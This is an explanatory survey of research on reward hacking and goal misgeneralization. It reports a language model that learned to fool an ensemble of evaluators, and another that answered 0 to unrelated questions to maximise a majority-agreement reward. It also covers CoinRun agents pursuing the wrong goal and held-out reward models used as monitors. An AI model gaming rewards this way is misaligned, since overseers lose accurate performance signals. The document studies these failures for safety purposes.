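*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics with rewards from several evaluator models instead of one. The reward rose more smoothly, but when training continued for a long time, the outcome was the same as with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model had found ways to get high scores that worked on all the evaluators.

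The other experiment rewarded agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The model answered each question several times and received a reward for every answer that matched the majority. After 846 training steps, it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated questions. In one case, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sugar before it answered 0. All the answers matched, so the reward was at its maximum. Agreement among a model's answers can be evidence that they are correct, but it stops being evidence when the model is rewarded for agreeing.

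A developer can keep some reward models out of training and use them only to monitor the policy. If the held-out models' scores fall while the training reward rises, the policy is probably exploiting errors that they don't share. The models should come from different pretraining runs, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from the same run still gave inflated scores to outputs selected using one another. People still need to rate a sample of current outputs to find errors common to all the models.

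### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also learn a shortcut, such as pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal.

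The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across training seeds, so an ensemble of such agents would probably agree on running past the coin, just as networks that had all learned colour agreed on the reversed images. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different wrong rules. This mismatch might provide a warning within a single agent, but they did not test whether it does.

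### Does disagreement reveal the moved coin?

The evidence is limited. Experiments have tested ensembles of agents on new levels and have tested requests for help when the coin was moved, but none of those described here measured how much an ensemble disagreed when the coin was moved.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) ran the closest ensemble experiment in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained five agents with different seeds on a simplified CoinRun whose only danger was lava. On new levels, they used the mean and standard deviation of the agents' estimates of future reward to predict when the agent was about to fall into the lava. For agents trained on only ten levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or with more training levels. The coin was still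 on the right, so the experiment tested whether disagreement reveals inexperience, not whether it reveals a wrong goal.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) also successfully used disagreement on unfamiliar levels. Its agent acts when an ensemble agrees on an action and explores when it doesn't. After training on 200 mazes, the agent solved 83% of new ones, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. But the new mazes had the same goal, and an ensemble that agreed on the wrong goal would never trigger exploration.

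In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did move the coin. Their agent could request help from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, and did so whenever its uncertainty about the next action exceeded a threshold set on ordinary levels. Over 1,000 levels, help raised the success rate, but the agent rarely requested it when passing the coin. Most requests came after the agent had reached the far wall and found no coin there.

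Requesting help at random worked better than any of the five measures of action uncertainty, probably because some requests came early enough to matter. A detector of unusual inputs did about as well as random requests, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when to hand control to the second agent. The helper given the screen image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the original agent's internal features, handed over control more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to hand over control near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, an ensemble built on those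 features couldn't react to the coin either.

A broader comparison supports using the screen. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and handing over at random was among the strongest methods. When they trained helpers on the test conditions, helpers whose inputs included the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that used only the agent's internal state. They did not test ensembles.

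The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could train ten agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then compare how often the agents choose different actions near a moved coin and at similar places in ordinary levels. They could repeat this with agents trained to differ from one another, since agents that differ only in their random seed will probably share the same wrong goal.

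Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find the coin anywhere after training with it spread over the last 20% of each level. Both changes require the developer to suspect that the coin's position matters. The agent in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* instead continued learning on levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.
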